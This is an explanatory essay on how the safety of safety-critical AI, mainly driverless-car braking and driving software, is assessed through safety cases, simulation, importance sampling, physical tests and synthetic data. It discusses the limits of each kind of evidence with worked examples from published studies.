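# Evidence for the safety of safety-critical AI: simulation, synthetic data, regulatory sandboxes, developer self-assessment and physical testing

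## What counts as evidence that a safety-critical AI system is safe?

Safety-critical AI is AI whose failure can kill, injure or do comparable harm. Examples include software that steers driverless cars, helps doctors read scans or helps fly aircraft. Safety-critical systems are much older than AI. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, lists anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines, train control and the emergency shutdown of reactors among them. Engineers have made some safety-critical systems very dependable. The fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

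The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. They count a system as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting, so a safe system can still carry some risk. The tolerable level differs between passenger and military flights, and engineers cannot set it without companies, regulators and the public. A safety claim therefore needs a risk threshold, which testing cannot determine.

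Assurance is justified confidence in a stated safety claim, or the work that produces it. In many industries that work leads to a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians", and the evidence might be a test log. The argument explains why the log supports the claim. It is usually the part most open to dispute, because critics may accept that every test took place as reported and still doubt that the tests support the claim.

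A safety case is also limited to the system's operating conditions, which are the places, weather, users and tasks for which the makers intend the system to be safe. For example, a safety case for daylight driving doesn't support any conclusion about driving at night. In driving, the operating conditions are usually called the "operational design domain".

### One braking system and three claims

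Automatic braking for pedestrians is a good example because one such system has a complete published safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present the system, SMIRK, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. It is a research prototype that exists only in a driving simulator. They released the code and the safety case together, with a warning that nobody should ever use the system in a real vehicle.

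When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network examines the camera image and draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. A second network measures how far the image departs from the training images and rejects it if the difference is too large. A few hand-written rules then reject implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If a detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full force. The system can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking hard for something that is not one, which the team calls ghost braking. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

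SMIRK's operating conditions are deliberately narrow: a single-lane country road with clear markings, a top speed of 70 km/h, clear daytime weather, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, six features of the scene (the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and angle, and the car's speed) produce 2,430 combinations when each takes a handful of values. The team ran 25 of these combinations. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In 13 further scenarios, a cone, cube or other plain shape crossed the road, and SMIRK did not brake in any of them.

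Three different claims might rest on these numbers:

1. SMIRK passed these tests.
2. SMIRK will do as well anywhere in its operating conditions.
3. SMIRK causes serious harm less often than a stated rate, say one death per hundred million kilometres.

The published logs are almost enough to establish whether SMIRK passed. Whether it would do as well on every daylight country road depends on how closely the 25 scenes resemble the others it would encounter there. Estimating a rate of harm requires facts that no list of scenarios contains, such as how often people step out in front of such cars, how badly a collision at a given speed injures them, and how often the car brakes unnecessarily. The tally of 23 out of 25 gives every scenario the same weight, although a pedestrian 15 metres ahead and one 60 metres ahead are unlikely to appear equally often on a real road.

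### Where the evidence comes from

Developers and regulators draw on five main sources of evidence. In a simulation study, the system acts in a simulated world that responds to its actions. If the car brakes, for example, the pedestrian gets across and the scene continues. Engineers can repeat dangerous situations as often as they like without hurting anyone. SMIRK's tests in 25 scenarios are an example of a simulation study.

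Synthetic data are artificially generated images, records or sensor readings used in place of recorded ones. The system responds to each item, and its response does not affect the next item. SMIRK's developers scripted 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with plain shapes. These scenes produced about 185 gigabytes of data, including the exact position of every pedestrian.

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a developer tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. It produces approvals, reports and guidance, but Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) say in *AI Sandboxes* that it cannot by itself validate the technology or certify that the technology is safe.

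In developer self-assessment, the company that built a system judges whether it is safe or complies with the law. That company knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. Development and testing can be partly separated even within a project. For example, one firm led the training of SMIRK's detector, and engineers from another then tested it on images not used in development, though both firms belonged to the same consortium.

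Physical testing puts the real system among real hardware, people or surroundings, and it comes in grades:

- Hardware wired to a simulated world. The car's actual computer, and perhaps its sensors or brakes, receive signals from a simulator. Delays and interface faults show up here that software alone would hide.
- A closed track, where a real car meets a dummy pedestrian on a road without traffic.
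- A supervised field trial in the setting of intended use, with limits on where the car may go and a person ready to intervene.
- Everyday use, with in-service monitoring to collect what goes wrong.

Singh and colleagues argue that the later stages in a similar sequence of their own do not replace the earlier ones. Each stage drops a different simplifying assumption and brings in a different risk, so a month of uneventful field driving would not make up for a missing test of how the brakes respond to a corrupted signal.

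### Four ways a result can mislead

Singh and colleagues sort the weaknesses of test evidence into six kinds. Two concern security and governance, such as a test that uses too weak an attacker, or a regulator's report that readers treat as covering more than its legal scope. The other four can affect almost any test, and SMIRK provides an example of each.

A safety test can use the wrong measure. To score SMIRK's detector, Borg and colleagues compared the box it drew around a pedestrian with the correct box, which the simulator supplied. They divided the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a correct detection, and anything lower counted as a false positive, as if the detector had mistaken a cone for a pedestrian. Many of these "false positives" were distant children whom the detector had found but boxed badly, and braking for them would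 have been right. This measure made the system look worse than it was, but a wrong measure can just as easily make a system look better. SMIRK scored 25 out of 25 when judged by whether it braked, but 23 when judged by whether it avoided hitting anyone.

A test result can reflect faults in the test equipment rather than in the system. All the simulated pedestrians in SMIRK's tests, from the child to the construction worker, had the same radar signature, and the team concedes that better signatures might have changed the results. One of the two collisions also looks odd. The pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK braked, yet the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. In the other collision, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, but braking slowed the car from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. Perhaps the brake signal came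 late in the first collision, or the simulated brakes or the speed log malfunctioned, any of which could have produced the 15.99 figure even if the detector worked perfectly.

Test conditions can differ from conditions in use. Nothing appears on SMIRK's test road unless somebody scripts it, and apart from drifting clouds the scenery barely changes. A real country road in good weather can have deer, fallen branches, people with prams and scarecrows in the next field. The same problem affects systems other than cars. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a robotic arm meant to grasp debris in orbit. Some of the arm's requirements appeared to be satisfied in simulation, but a physical testbed then exposed the limits of the hardware.

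Finally, there can be too few trials. The 25 scenarios were supposed to include every pairing of two feature values at least once, but six appearances and five walking angles already make 30 pairs, and each scenario holds only one of them. Only one scenario had the pedestrian coming straight at the car, and it ended in the collision at almost full speed. One attempt is not enough to tell whether that failure is rare or typical. The team did repeat every scenario with its numbers shifted by up to 10 percent, which shows some stability close to the chosen values but adds no new kinds of scene. Bounding the probability of a rare failure takes far more than 25 trials.

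### From a result to a claim about deployment

To keep these weaknesses in view, Singh and colleagues propose stating any result in a fixed form, roughly as follows: in environment S, under assumptions A, with interventions I and measurement procedure M, system U has property P over scenarios C, with uncertainty Q. They add that such a statement supports a deployment claim D but does not prove it. Their environments include simulators, hardware rigs and supervised trials on real streets, so the form also applies to physical tests.

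For SMIRK, the claim might be that in 25 scenarios on an empty daylight road, run in one commercial simulator, the system starts to brake as soon as a collision is less than four seconds away. The claim would also state the assumption that the simulator's camera images, radar echoes and brakes behave enough like real ones, and the uncertainty left by one run of each scenario and one slightly altered repeat. This is clumsier and much less quotable than "SMIRK brakes for pedestrians every time", but the logs can support it.

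The case for "supports" over "proves" turns on the assumptions. Singh and colleagues group them under six heads:

- fidelity: the test reproduces the physical behaviour that matters;
- coverage: the scenarios include the situations that matter;
- observability: the instruments record what is needed to explain a failure;
- containment: the set-up limits the harm if something fails;
- transfer: there is a reason to expect the same results outside;
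- governance: somebody can audit the evidence.

More runs of the same test cannot show whether its results hold outside the test. A thousand further runs on SMIRK's simulated road would reduce the uncertainty about how SMIRK performs on that road, but would not show whether the road resembles one in Sweden. Saving the software versions and random seeds lets anyone reproduce the result exactly, but does not show this either. Checking it requires comparing results from inside the test with results from outside it.

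On their account, results usually mislead because their assumptions go unstated and readers supply the most generous ones, such as that the modelled physics matches the real physics or that the scenarios cover everything that can happen. Writing an assumption down lets critics challenge it. But people can write down only the assumptions they have noticed, and the events that injure people may well include some that nobody considered. Stating assumptions also leaves open how much support a result gives, so Singh and colleagues add a rule for combining several grades of evidence into one verdict.

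### Why learned systems strain older practice

Engineers who certify aircraft or railways are already familiar with this. Lee and colleagues describe their safety cases as relying on a precise specification, a systematic search for hazards, components that give the same output for the same input, and a design that doesn't change until the next certification. Machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples, makes several of these less dependable.

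The specification is the first thing lost with machine learning. The National Academies point out that nobody knows how to state formally what makes an array of pixels a picture of a car. "Pedestrian" is no easier to define. Training examples serve as the specification instead, and they always leave gaps because no one can collect every possible combination of camera image and other sensor reading. SMIRK's detector learned from three figures in the simulator's catalogue, so its definition of a person is, in effect, a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business dress.

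It is also hard to infer how a trained network will behave between tested inputs. An engineer who has tested a conventional controller at 40 and 60 km/h can often use its formula to argue how it will behave at 50. For a trained network, the National Academies say that safety rests on assuming a kind of smoothness, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between theirs. This assumption is weak for camera images. Measured pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other, so it is difficult to say which inputs the examples cover. Networks also learn accidental cues. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, and a test set would not have revealed this if its bears also appeared in snow.

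SMIRK's developers kept the child figure out of training, and in the final tests the system still detected it in 99.4 percent of images where it was within 80 metres. This is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the detector generalised beyond the three adult figures it was trained on, though the simulated background hardly varied.

Another difficulty is the gap between error rates in machine learning and in safety-critical engineering. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent, whereas the National Academies cite failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because it compares errors per picture with failures of a whole subsystem, and a car that takes ten pictures a second can miss a pedestrian in one and still stop. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because whatever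 hides a person in one frame, such as low sun or a dark coat, will probably hide them in the next.

Developers also have to keep collecting new examples and retraining, because vehicles encounter things on the road that were in no training set. Retraining can alter behaviour on old inputs as well as new ones, which puts earlier test results in doubt. Even an added safeguard can shift the risk. When Borg and colleagues switched on the network that rejects unfamiliar images, false positives within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, while missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972, out of about 158,000 images. The trade may have been sensible, since the detector alone had produced too many false positives for the project's own limit, and with the extra network it met all the requirements. But earlier tests of the detector alone would not have shown how the combined system behaves.

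Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and can update at will, so the application's owner cannot freeze the configuration that the safety case describes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who come to AI from assuring systems such as aircraft flight control, put "What is the system?" first among their questions in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. For a braking system, the answer would have to include the radar, the brakes, the driver and the exact version of each trained network. Evidence from one version carries over to the next only if somebody can show that the difference between them does not matter.

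## What can a simulation study show, and do its results hold in the real world?

A simulated car differs from a real one far more than one software version differs from the next, so applying simulation results to real roads needs at least as much justification as applying one version's test results to the next. How much it needs depends on how the results will be used. Simulation is good at finding faults, which engineers can then check on the real car. It is much harder to get a trustworthy crash rate from simulation, or to conclude from a simulated pass that the real car would pass too.

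### One run, step by step

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, tested automatic braking for a pedestrian who crosses a straight road, much as SMIRK's developers did. Their driving software was Autoware Mini, a small open-source system that researchers at the University of Tartu also run on a real Lexus. One run goes as follows:

1. The tester defines the scenario with three numbers: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and how close the car gets before the pedestrian sets off.
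2. The simulator computes what the car's laser scanner would pick up in the scene at that instant.
3. The driving software processes those readings as it would on a road and sends out steering and braking commands.
4. A physics model moves the car accordingly, the simulator moves the pedestrian, and the new scene supplies the next set of sensor readings.
5. When the run ends, a scoring program checks the record. The run counts as a failure if the car came too close to the pedestrian while still moving. A separate score, on a continuous scale, records how near the run came to failing.

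Sensing, action and response repeat in small time steps until the run ends. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes what the sensors pick up next. Small steering errors can therefore add up, which cannot happen when a system is tested on recorded images. The car drifts, the next view comes from the wrong place in the lane, and eventually the car may leave the road.

One run of this braking test took about 30 seconds of computer time. A motorway test of a second system, FrenetiX, took more than five minutes. Ten million runs of even the faster test would take one machine over nine years, which makes rare failures hard to measure.

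### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Sorokin and colleagues used a search program to look for failures in driving software. It starts with 20 scenarios, keeps the ones that came closest to a collision, mixes and alters their numbers, and runs the new scenarios. When the program used only a detailed simulator, about 20 percent of the runs ended in failure. When it could also send some scenarios to a simulator that needs less computing, which made better use of its time, 60 percent did. The driving software was the same in both campaigns, so the percentages mostly measure how good the search was, not how often the software would fail on a road.

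Researchers have recently begun using language models in this search. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), Hodge, Paterson and Alexander use one model to write unusual test scenes for an autonomous system and a second to criticise each draft. A simulator runs the scenes that pass this review, and the scores determine whether the next scene resembles a promising earlier one or is something new. The method runs on a laptop and can find situations that a human tester might not have thought of, but it is not designed to produce a failure rate.

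To estimate a failure rate, the tester also needs to know how often each scenario occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, borrow the operational profile from software engineering. The profile adds a probability to each item in the list of operating conditions. They define the probability of failure per scenario as the sum of the probabilities of all scenarios in which the system fails. (For continuous quantities such as speed, the sum becomes an integral.) A failure that requires a very unlikely coincidence adds almost nothing to this sum, even if it looks alarming.

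The difference matters when engineers decide what to fix. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A clever search might find dozens of these bugs, but fixing them all would make the product barely safer if a bug that causes a failure every five years remained. Random driving tends to find the more frequent bugs first. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. They add that testers can still estimate a failure rate from chosen scenarios if they account for how common each kind of scenario is.

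### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling is the standard way to include that information. The tester makes dangerous situations much more common in the test than in real life, then gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate.

Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The tester draws n scenarios from q and computes

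crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum over all runs of c(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where c(x) is 1 if the run ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. On average each scenario turns up in proportion to q(x) and carries a weight of p(x)/q(x), so q cancels and leaves p(x) × c(x), the same quantity that ordinary sampling would estimate.

Suppose that in one of every 10,000 encounters a pedestrian steps out late, and that the car hits a fifth of these people and nobody else. The true rate is then one collision in 50,000 encounters, or 0.00002. A thousand ordinary runs would probably include no late pedestrian, giving an estimate of zero. If each run instead has a 50 percent chance of including one, about 500 will, and the car will hit about 100 of those pedestrians. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to about 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives about 0.00002. The typical error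 is about 10 percent, and ordinary sampling would need around 5.6 million runs to match it.

The 0.0001 in that calculation came from a model of traffic, not from the test. If people on the streets in question actually step out late once in 2,000 encounters, the true collision rate is 0.0001, five times the estimate. This error would not show up in the results, however many runs there were.

Leaving an event out of the traffic model is worse still. If the model has no electric scooters riding against the traffic, the test never includes them, and the estimated crash rate excludes any crashes involving them. The method also needs q(x) to be above zero wherever a crash is possible in the modelled traffic. If q(x) is above zero but very small there, the estimate will usually be too low, until the test samples one such crash, whose enormous weight makes the estimate far too high.

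### From dense learning to a crash rate per mile

The best-known use of importance sampling on driving software is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. Feng, Sun and colleagues filled a simulated road with vehicles that mostly behave as recorded human drivers do. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in sharply. The team trained the network by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), and the reward was higher the less the final crash estimate would vary.

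Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, in which the network only had to cause crashes. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and these moments obscured the few informative ones. The team deleted the uneventful moments and joined up what remained, which is why the method is called "dense". In the simpler task, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps, after which the network learned to cause crashes.

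The main experiment used 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway to estimate the crash rate with an error margin of no more than 30 percent. This took 190 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and an average of 91,000 in accelerated traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were roughly 20,000 times as frequent in the accelerated traffic, but after weighting, the rate for each type of crash matched the rate in ordinary simulated traffic, within the precision of the estimates. On full-length trips of 25 kilometres, the gain was smaller, at about 940 times.

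Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source system Autoware, in virtual traffic on two empty test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They calculate that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each.

The researchers call their estimates unbiased, meaning that, on average, the accelerated test gives the same answer as a test in the modelled ordinary traffic. The 190 million drives they saved were simulated drives in that model. They also assert that results in the model can represent safety in the real world, because the model comes entirely from recorded driving. The speed-up can't support that claim. Recordings contain few crashes, so they provide little evidence of how people behave just before one, and the model covered moving vehicles and road layout but not weather.

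Some of the same researchers later worked on this weakness. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026; first version 2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues accept that a traffic model can reproduce everyday driving and still get the rate of crashes wrong, so they add human error. Each simulated driver has some probability of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. The team runs the simulation, compares the mix of crashes with accident records, adjusts the probability of each kind of error, and repeats until the two are close. They adjust in rounds because the method assumes that the crashes an error causes rise in proportion to its probability, which they accept is true only for small changes.

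After this tuning, the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues suggest when they take it as confirmation of the model in *Part II* (2026). They had adjusted the simulated drivers to fit accident records, and a fitted model should agree with the kind of data used to fit it. A better check would be to tune the model on one city and predict the crashes in another. Even then, the records describe how people drive around each other, and they may drive differently around a driverless car.

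In this simulated traffic, the latest version of Autoware crashed about three times per thousand miles, a thousand times as often as the average human driver. It also failed 8 of 14 tests of basic skills. It hit pedestrians in 79 percent of the cases where they crossed away from a crosswalk, but in none of the 50 cases where they crossed at one. The researchers had bypassed the car's perception and given the software the true position of every object, so these were planning failures. The crash rate doesn't account for anything the sensors might have missed.

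They repeated part of the work on a test track with a real Lincoln, and report a variety of crashes, consistent with the simulation. This is a limited check on the simulation because the real car ran the same software among the same virtual traffic, again with perception bypassed. The track added real tyres, brakes and delays, but no real pedestrians, drivers or sensor readings. They also give no crash rate for the track to compare with the simulated one.

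### A toy car and its digital twin

Comparing simulation directly with reality requires running the same test in both. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, made this affordable by using a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car, which drove itself using a camera around an 11-metre indoor track with no traffic. They rebuilt the track in a simulator from a photograph and matched the simulated camera's height, lens settings and frame rate to those of the real camera.

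Three neural network designs steered the car. Each had one copy trained on laps of the real track and another trained on laps of the simulated track. All six copies drove 50 laps in normal conditions without leaving the road. The spread of steering angles was statistically indistinguishable between the real and simulated cars, but their position in the lane differed significantly. The real car followed a more jagged line with more frequent corrections, and its networks' outputs were more uncertain.

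The researchers then degraded the camera images while the car drove. They used 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes of brightness, at five strengths each. With three networks, this made 285 configurations, each run for one lap in simulation and one on the real car. They scored every lap for severity, from zero for a clean lap to 15 for a car that left the track for good in the first sector. The two scores matched in 165 configurations (58 percent). The score was worse on the real car in 76 and worse in simulation in 44.

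The totals look much closer than that. The simulated car completed 88 clean laps and the real one 79, because mismatches in one direction partly cancelled mismatches in the other. Broken down by type of effect, the published counts come out as follows:

| Image effect | Configurations | Clean laps in simulation | Clean laps on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
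| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |

The simulator greatly underestimated how much changes in brightness and contrast would reduce performance, perhaps because the light varies in a real room but did not vary in the simulation. It somewhat overestimated the effect of low resolution. An overall correction factor would therefore make some of these predictions worse.

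For a safety claim, the passes in simulation matter most. Stocco and colleagues examined 86 configurations in which the simulated car completed a clean lap. The real car left the road in 25 of them, and in 21 of those it could not get back. To reduce physical testing, they skipped the real test if the network had been fairly certain of its outputs in simulation. This removed 44 of the 86 physical tests, including 4 that would have been failures. They put the loss at 5 percent, which is right as a share of all the tests, but the 4 missed failures are 16 percent of the 25 failures.

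Deliberate attacks on the camera image gave the opposite result. The team added a faint pattern to every frame, or only to those near a bend, to push the steering to one side. In 36 configurations, the real car never did worse than the simulated one, and in 16 it did better. A clean, artificial image seems easier to attack than a noisy real one. So for this kind of attack on this car, any errors in the simulation overstated the danger.

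Several features of the design limit these results. Each network had separately trained copies for the simulated and real worlds, so some of the mismatch may come from training and not from the simulator. The team added all the fog, blur and attack patterns to the images by computer, even in the tests on the real car. The toy car had no instrument for measuring its position in the lane, so the researchers estimated it with another neural network, which was off by about 2.3 centimetres on average on a track 52 centimetres wide.

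### Runs and simulators that disagree

Each configuration also had only one lap per world, so some of the mismatches could be ordinary variation between runs. Even a simulated lap would often come out differently if repeated. Programmers call a test flaky if it passes once and fails the next time with nothing changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that flaky results were common across two open-source simulators and five test set-ups.

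*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes different results between runs of the same test to timing. A simulator runs several programs at once, the neural network takes slightly longer on some frames than on others, and messages between programs arrive late. A brake command that reaches the simulated car one step later can turn a near miss into a collision. Random numbers are not the main cause, since a tester can fix the seed that generates them.

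Real cars have delays too, so some variation is realistic. But in the simulation the variation comes from how busy the computer is, and nobody has checked that it resembles the variation in a car. It also makes passing a test once less informative. Liu and colleagues ran every skills test three times and counted any collision as a failure. That helps, but a collision that happens in one run out of ten would still be missed in all three runs about 73 percent of the time.

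Different simulators also produce different results. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one. The simple one gives the driving software the true position of every object and moves the car with simplified equations of motion, while the detailed one computes sensor readings or vehicle physics much more fully. The verdicts matched in 78.5 percent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX.

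Most of that agreement was on passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 percent of scenarios, so when at least one reported a failure, the other confirmed it only about 4 to 7 percent of the time. Sorokin and colleagues write that the simpler simulator usually missed failures that the detailed one caught, but the precision and recall figures in their footnote imply that false alarms were more common than missed failures. Still, when they took a sample of braking scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20 percent failed.

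One response, used in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), is to trust the tests on which simulators agree. This filters out failures caused by a quirk of one simulator, which helps a team that has more simulated failures than it can investigate. It is risky as evidence of safety, because two simulators can agree when both leave out the same thing, such as glare from a wet road. With a pair like Sorokin's, keeping only the agreed results would also discard nearly every failure that either simulator reported. Two detailed simulators would presumably agree more often than a simple one and a detailed one, but the results they agree on could still be wrong.

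Sorokin and colleagues treat the detailed simulator's results as the truth. They did not compare any scenario with a real drive, although both of their driving systems run on real research vehicles. Their study therefore shows how much a verdict can depend on the choice of simulator, but not which verdict a test with a real car would have produced.

### What academic researchers can and cannot test

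Nearly all of this evidence comes from universities. The researchers do not sell the cars, so they lose nothing by reporting a bad result, whereas a company would be unlikely to publish that its product crashes a thousand times as often as a human driver. The researchers also publish enough for others to repeat the work. Stocco and colleagues, for example, released their software and results, and put the cost of the car and track at about 500 dollars.

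Openness can also lead to repairs. During their tests, Liu and colleagues found that Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout. If another vehicle slightly crossed the line at a particular spot, the software replanned its path and then stopped permanently. The team reported the fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

Academic independence has a limit, though, because most of these teams were evaluating their own testing methods and had reason to want them to work. Feng and colleagues were showing that their accelerated traffic sped up testing, and Sorokin and colleagues that their search found more failures than rival methods. Such teams compare methods carefully but tend to do less to check whether the simulator resembles a real road, because the comparison is valid whether or not it does.

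The larger limit is that outside researchers lack access to companies' systems and simulators, and Liu and colleagues note that companies disclose little about their own test procedures. They also concede that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as that of Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, so Autoware's crash rate is not a guide to Waymo's. Similarly, a mismatch between a toy car and a public simulator does not show how far a company's private simulator departs from reality. That gap could be much smaller, since the private simulator may draw on years of fleet data, but outsiders have no way to tell.

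Liu and colleagues argue for black-box tests by third parties, which require no access to a car's internal workings, and they tried this on a Tesla Model 3. They fitted the car with a satellite positioning unit and ran ten cases on a track with a dummy child and a dummy vehicle. The Tesla passed them all. The researchers acknowledge that ten cases are too few to show much about the car's safety, but the tests needed no help from Tesla, since anyone can buy the car and test it with dummies. A simulation would have needed Tesla's help, because a tester must have the car's software and usually needs the company's cooperation to connect it to the simulator.

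### How closely does a simulator have to match?

Developers who rely on simulation can fairly reply to much of this that a simulator has to match the world only in the respects that matter to the claim, as the fidelity assumption of Singh and colleagues already allows. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even a crude simulator exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. Similarly, more realistic images would not have changed the roundabout result, because the fault lay in the planning software, which received perfect object positions throughout.

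The reply works well for finding faults, because engineers can check a suspected fault by reading the code or repeating the situation on a track. If the failure turns out to be a quirk of the simulator, they have lost little time. A pass gives them nothing specific to check. To rely on it, they have to know beforehand which features of the world matter, and the experiments suggest that people are not very good at guessing. Stocco and colleagues point out that anyone who compared only steering angles would have concluded that simulation transfers well. Lane position, which determines whether a car leaves the road, showed that it did not.

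A simulator should therefore be compared with reality on the quantity the claim is about, and in the cases that determine whether the claim holds. Agreement on 78.5 percent of scenarios is less reassuring once the failures are examined. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, risk estimation fidelity, which judges synthetic tests by how closely the resulting risk estimates match real outcomes rather than by how realistic the images look. They present it as a first step. It is hard to apply because real outcomes are scarcest for rare and serious failures, where the comparison would be most useful. More realistic sensor data from learned generators would help with perception but not with this shortage of real outcomes. Regulators can demand evidence that a simulator is credible, and statisticians can correct its results with a few real trials, but both approaches still require tests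 of the real car.

How closely a simulation must match real traffic also depends on the size of the difference it finds between the system and a human driver. Liu and colleagues found Autoware a thousand times worse than a human driver. Even if their traffic model were wrong by a factor of a hundred, Autoware would still be unfit for those streets. But if a simulation put a system's crash rate 20 percent below the human rate, the advantage would disappear if the true rate were a quarter higher than the estimate. Nothing in these studies suggests that anyone can model traffic that accurately. A system that is nearly ready for release is likely to resemble the second case.

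## Is testing on synthetic data alone enough?

A synthetic dataset does not react to the system being tested, so the test needs no model of how traffic behaves. The data must still include the cases that matter and represent them realistically enough. Synthetic data alone can be enough to find faults or choose between early prototypes, but not to support a claim about how often a released system will fail, mainly because the score does not show what the test left out.

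### How the data are made

One way to make synthetic data is to build a scene and compute what a sensor would record, as SMIRK's developers did with pedestrians. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used this method to make M-SYNTH, a set of 45,000 artificial mammograms described in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*. A program generates breast models of different sizes and densities, inserts lesions, and produces X-ray images at several exposure levels.

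Testers can also alter real recordings. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested software that spots road debris from a drone. Their real test set had only 76 images, so they made more by taking frames from drone videos of city roads and telling Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, what debris to add and where. A second model filtered out implausible results, a person reviewed the rest, and annotators marked the debris by hand.

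To produce synthetic patient records, a statistical model learns how age, blood pressure, diagnosis and other variables vary together in real records, then generates fictional patients with similar patterns. Generative networks learn from real images to produce similar new ones. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve through this competition. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images, and can then turn pure noise into a new image.

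World models are a newer source of synthetic data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes them as models that learn from images, video and other sensor data to predict how the surroundings will change. A driving world model can produce video of a street that no car has filmed. If it also responds to the car's steering and braking, the test becomes a closed-loop simulation, and the model needs to be compared with real driving like any other simulator.

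World models have two weaknesses as test generators. First, they generate video without a list of the objects in it, so somebody has to label the video afterwards, and a pedestrian who walks behind a van may not reappear on the other side. Second, they are trained mostly on drives that ended safely. If the software under test does something that drivers in the training videos never did, such as swerving onto a pavement, the model's prediction of what happens next is a guess, even though accuracy is especially important in such cases.

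### What a synthetic test offers

Scoring works as it does with real data. The system processes each item once, and a program compares its answers with the labels. Zhi and colleagues used the F1 score, a common measure for detectors:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect detector scores 1.

Synthetic data have considerable advantages for testing. In a rendered scene the labels are exact, because the program placed every object. Image generators don't offer this advantage, so the drone team's annotators had to draw boxes. Testers can generate as many rare or dangerous cases as they like, and can include equal numbers from every group of people. The FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI*, a page about its research programme, also lists the cost of real patient data, safety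 limits on collecting them, and privacy as reasons to use synthetic data.

Synthetic data protect privacy less than they appear to. A generator trained on patient records may reveal something about those patients, and the PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research* notes that the British medicines regulator commissioned a report on whether synthetic health data are still personal data in law. Blurring the source records to protect patients also makes the synthetic records less accurate. *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to put accuracy first and protect privacy by restricting who can use the data.

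### Where a generator knows least

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 scans, and a dangerous variant of a disease appears in one scan in 10,000. A generator trained on these scans has about five examples of the variant. It may leave the variant out, repeat the examples with small changes, or produce versions that no patient has ever had. A diagnostic system trained on the same scans is also likely to do badly on the variant, so this is where testing is most needed. Generating more synthetic scans would not add any real examples of the variant.

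The same limit applies when developers use synthetic data to balance a dataset. A developer can generate equal numbers of synthetic patients from every ethnic group, but if the source data include only 30 people from one group, every synthetic member of that group is a variation on those 30.

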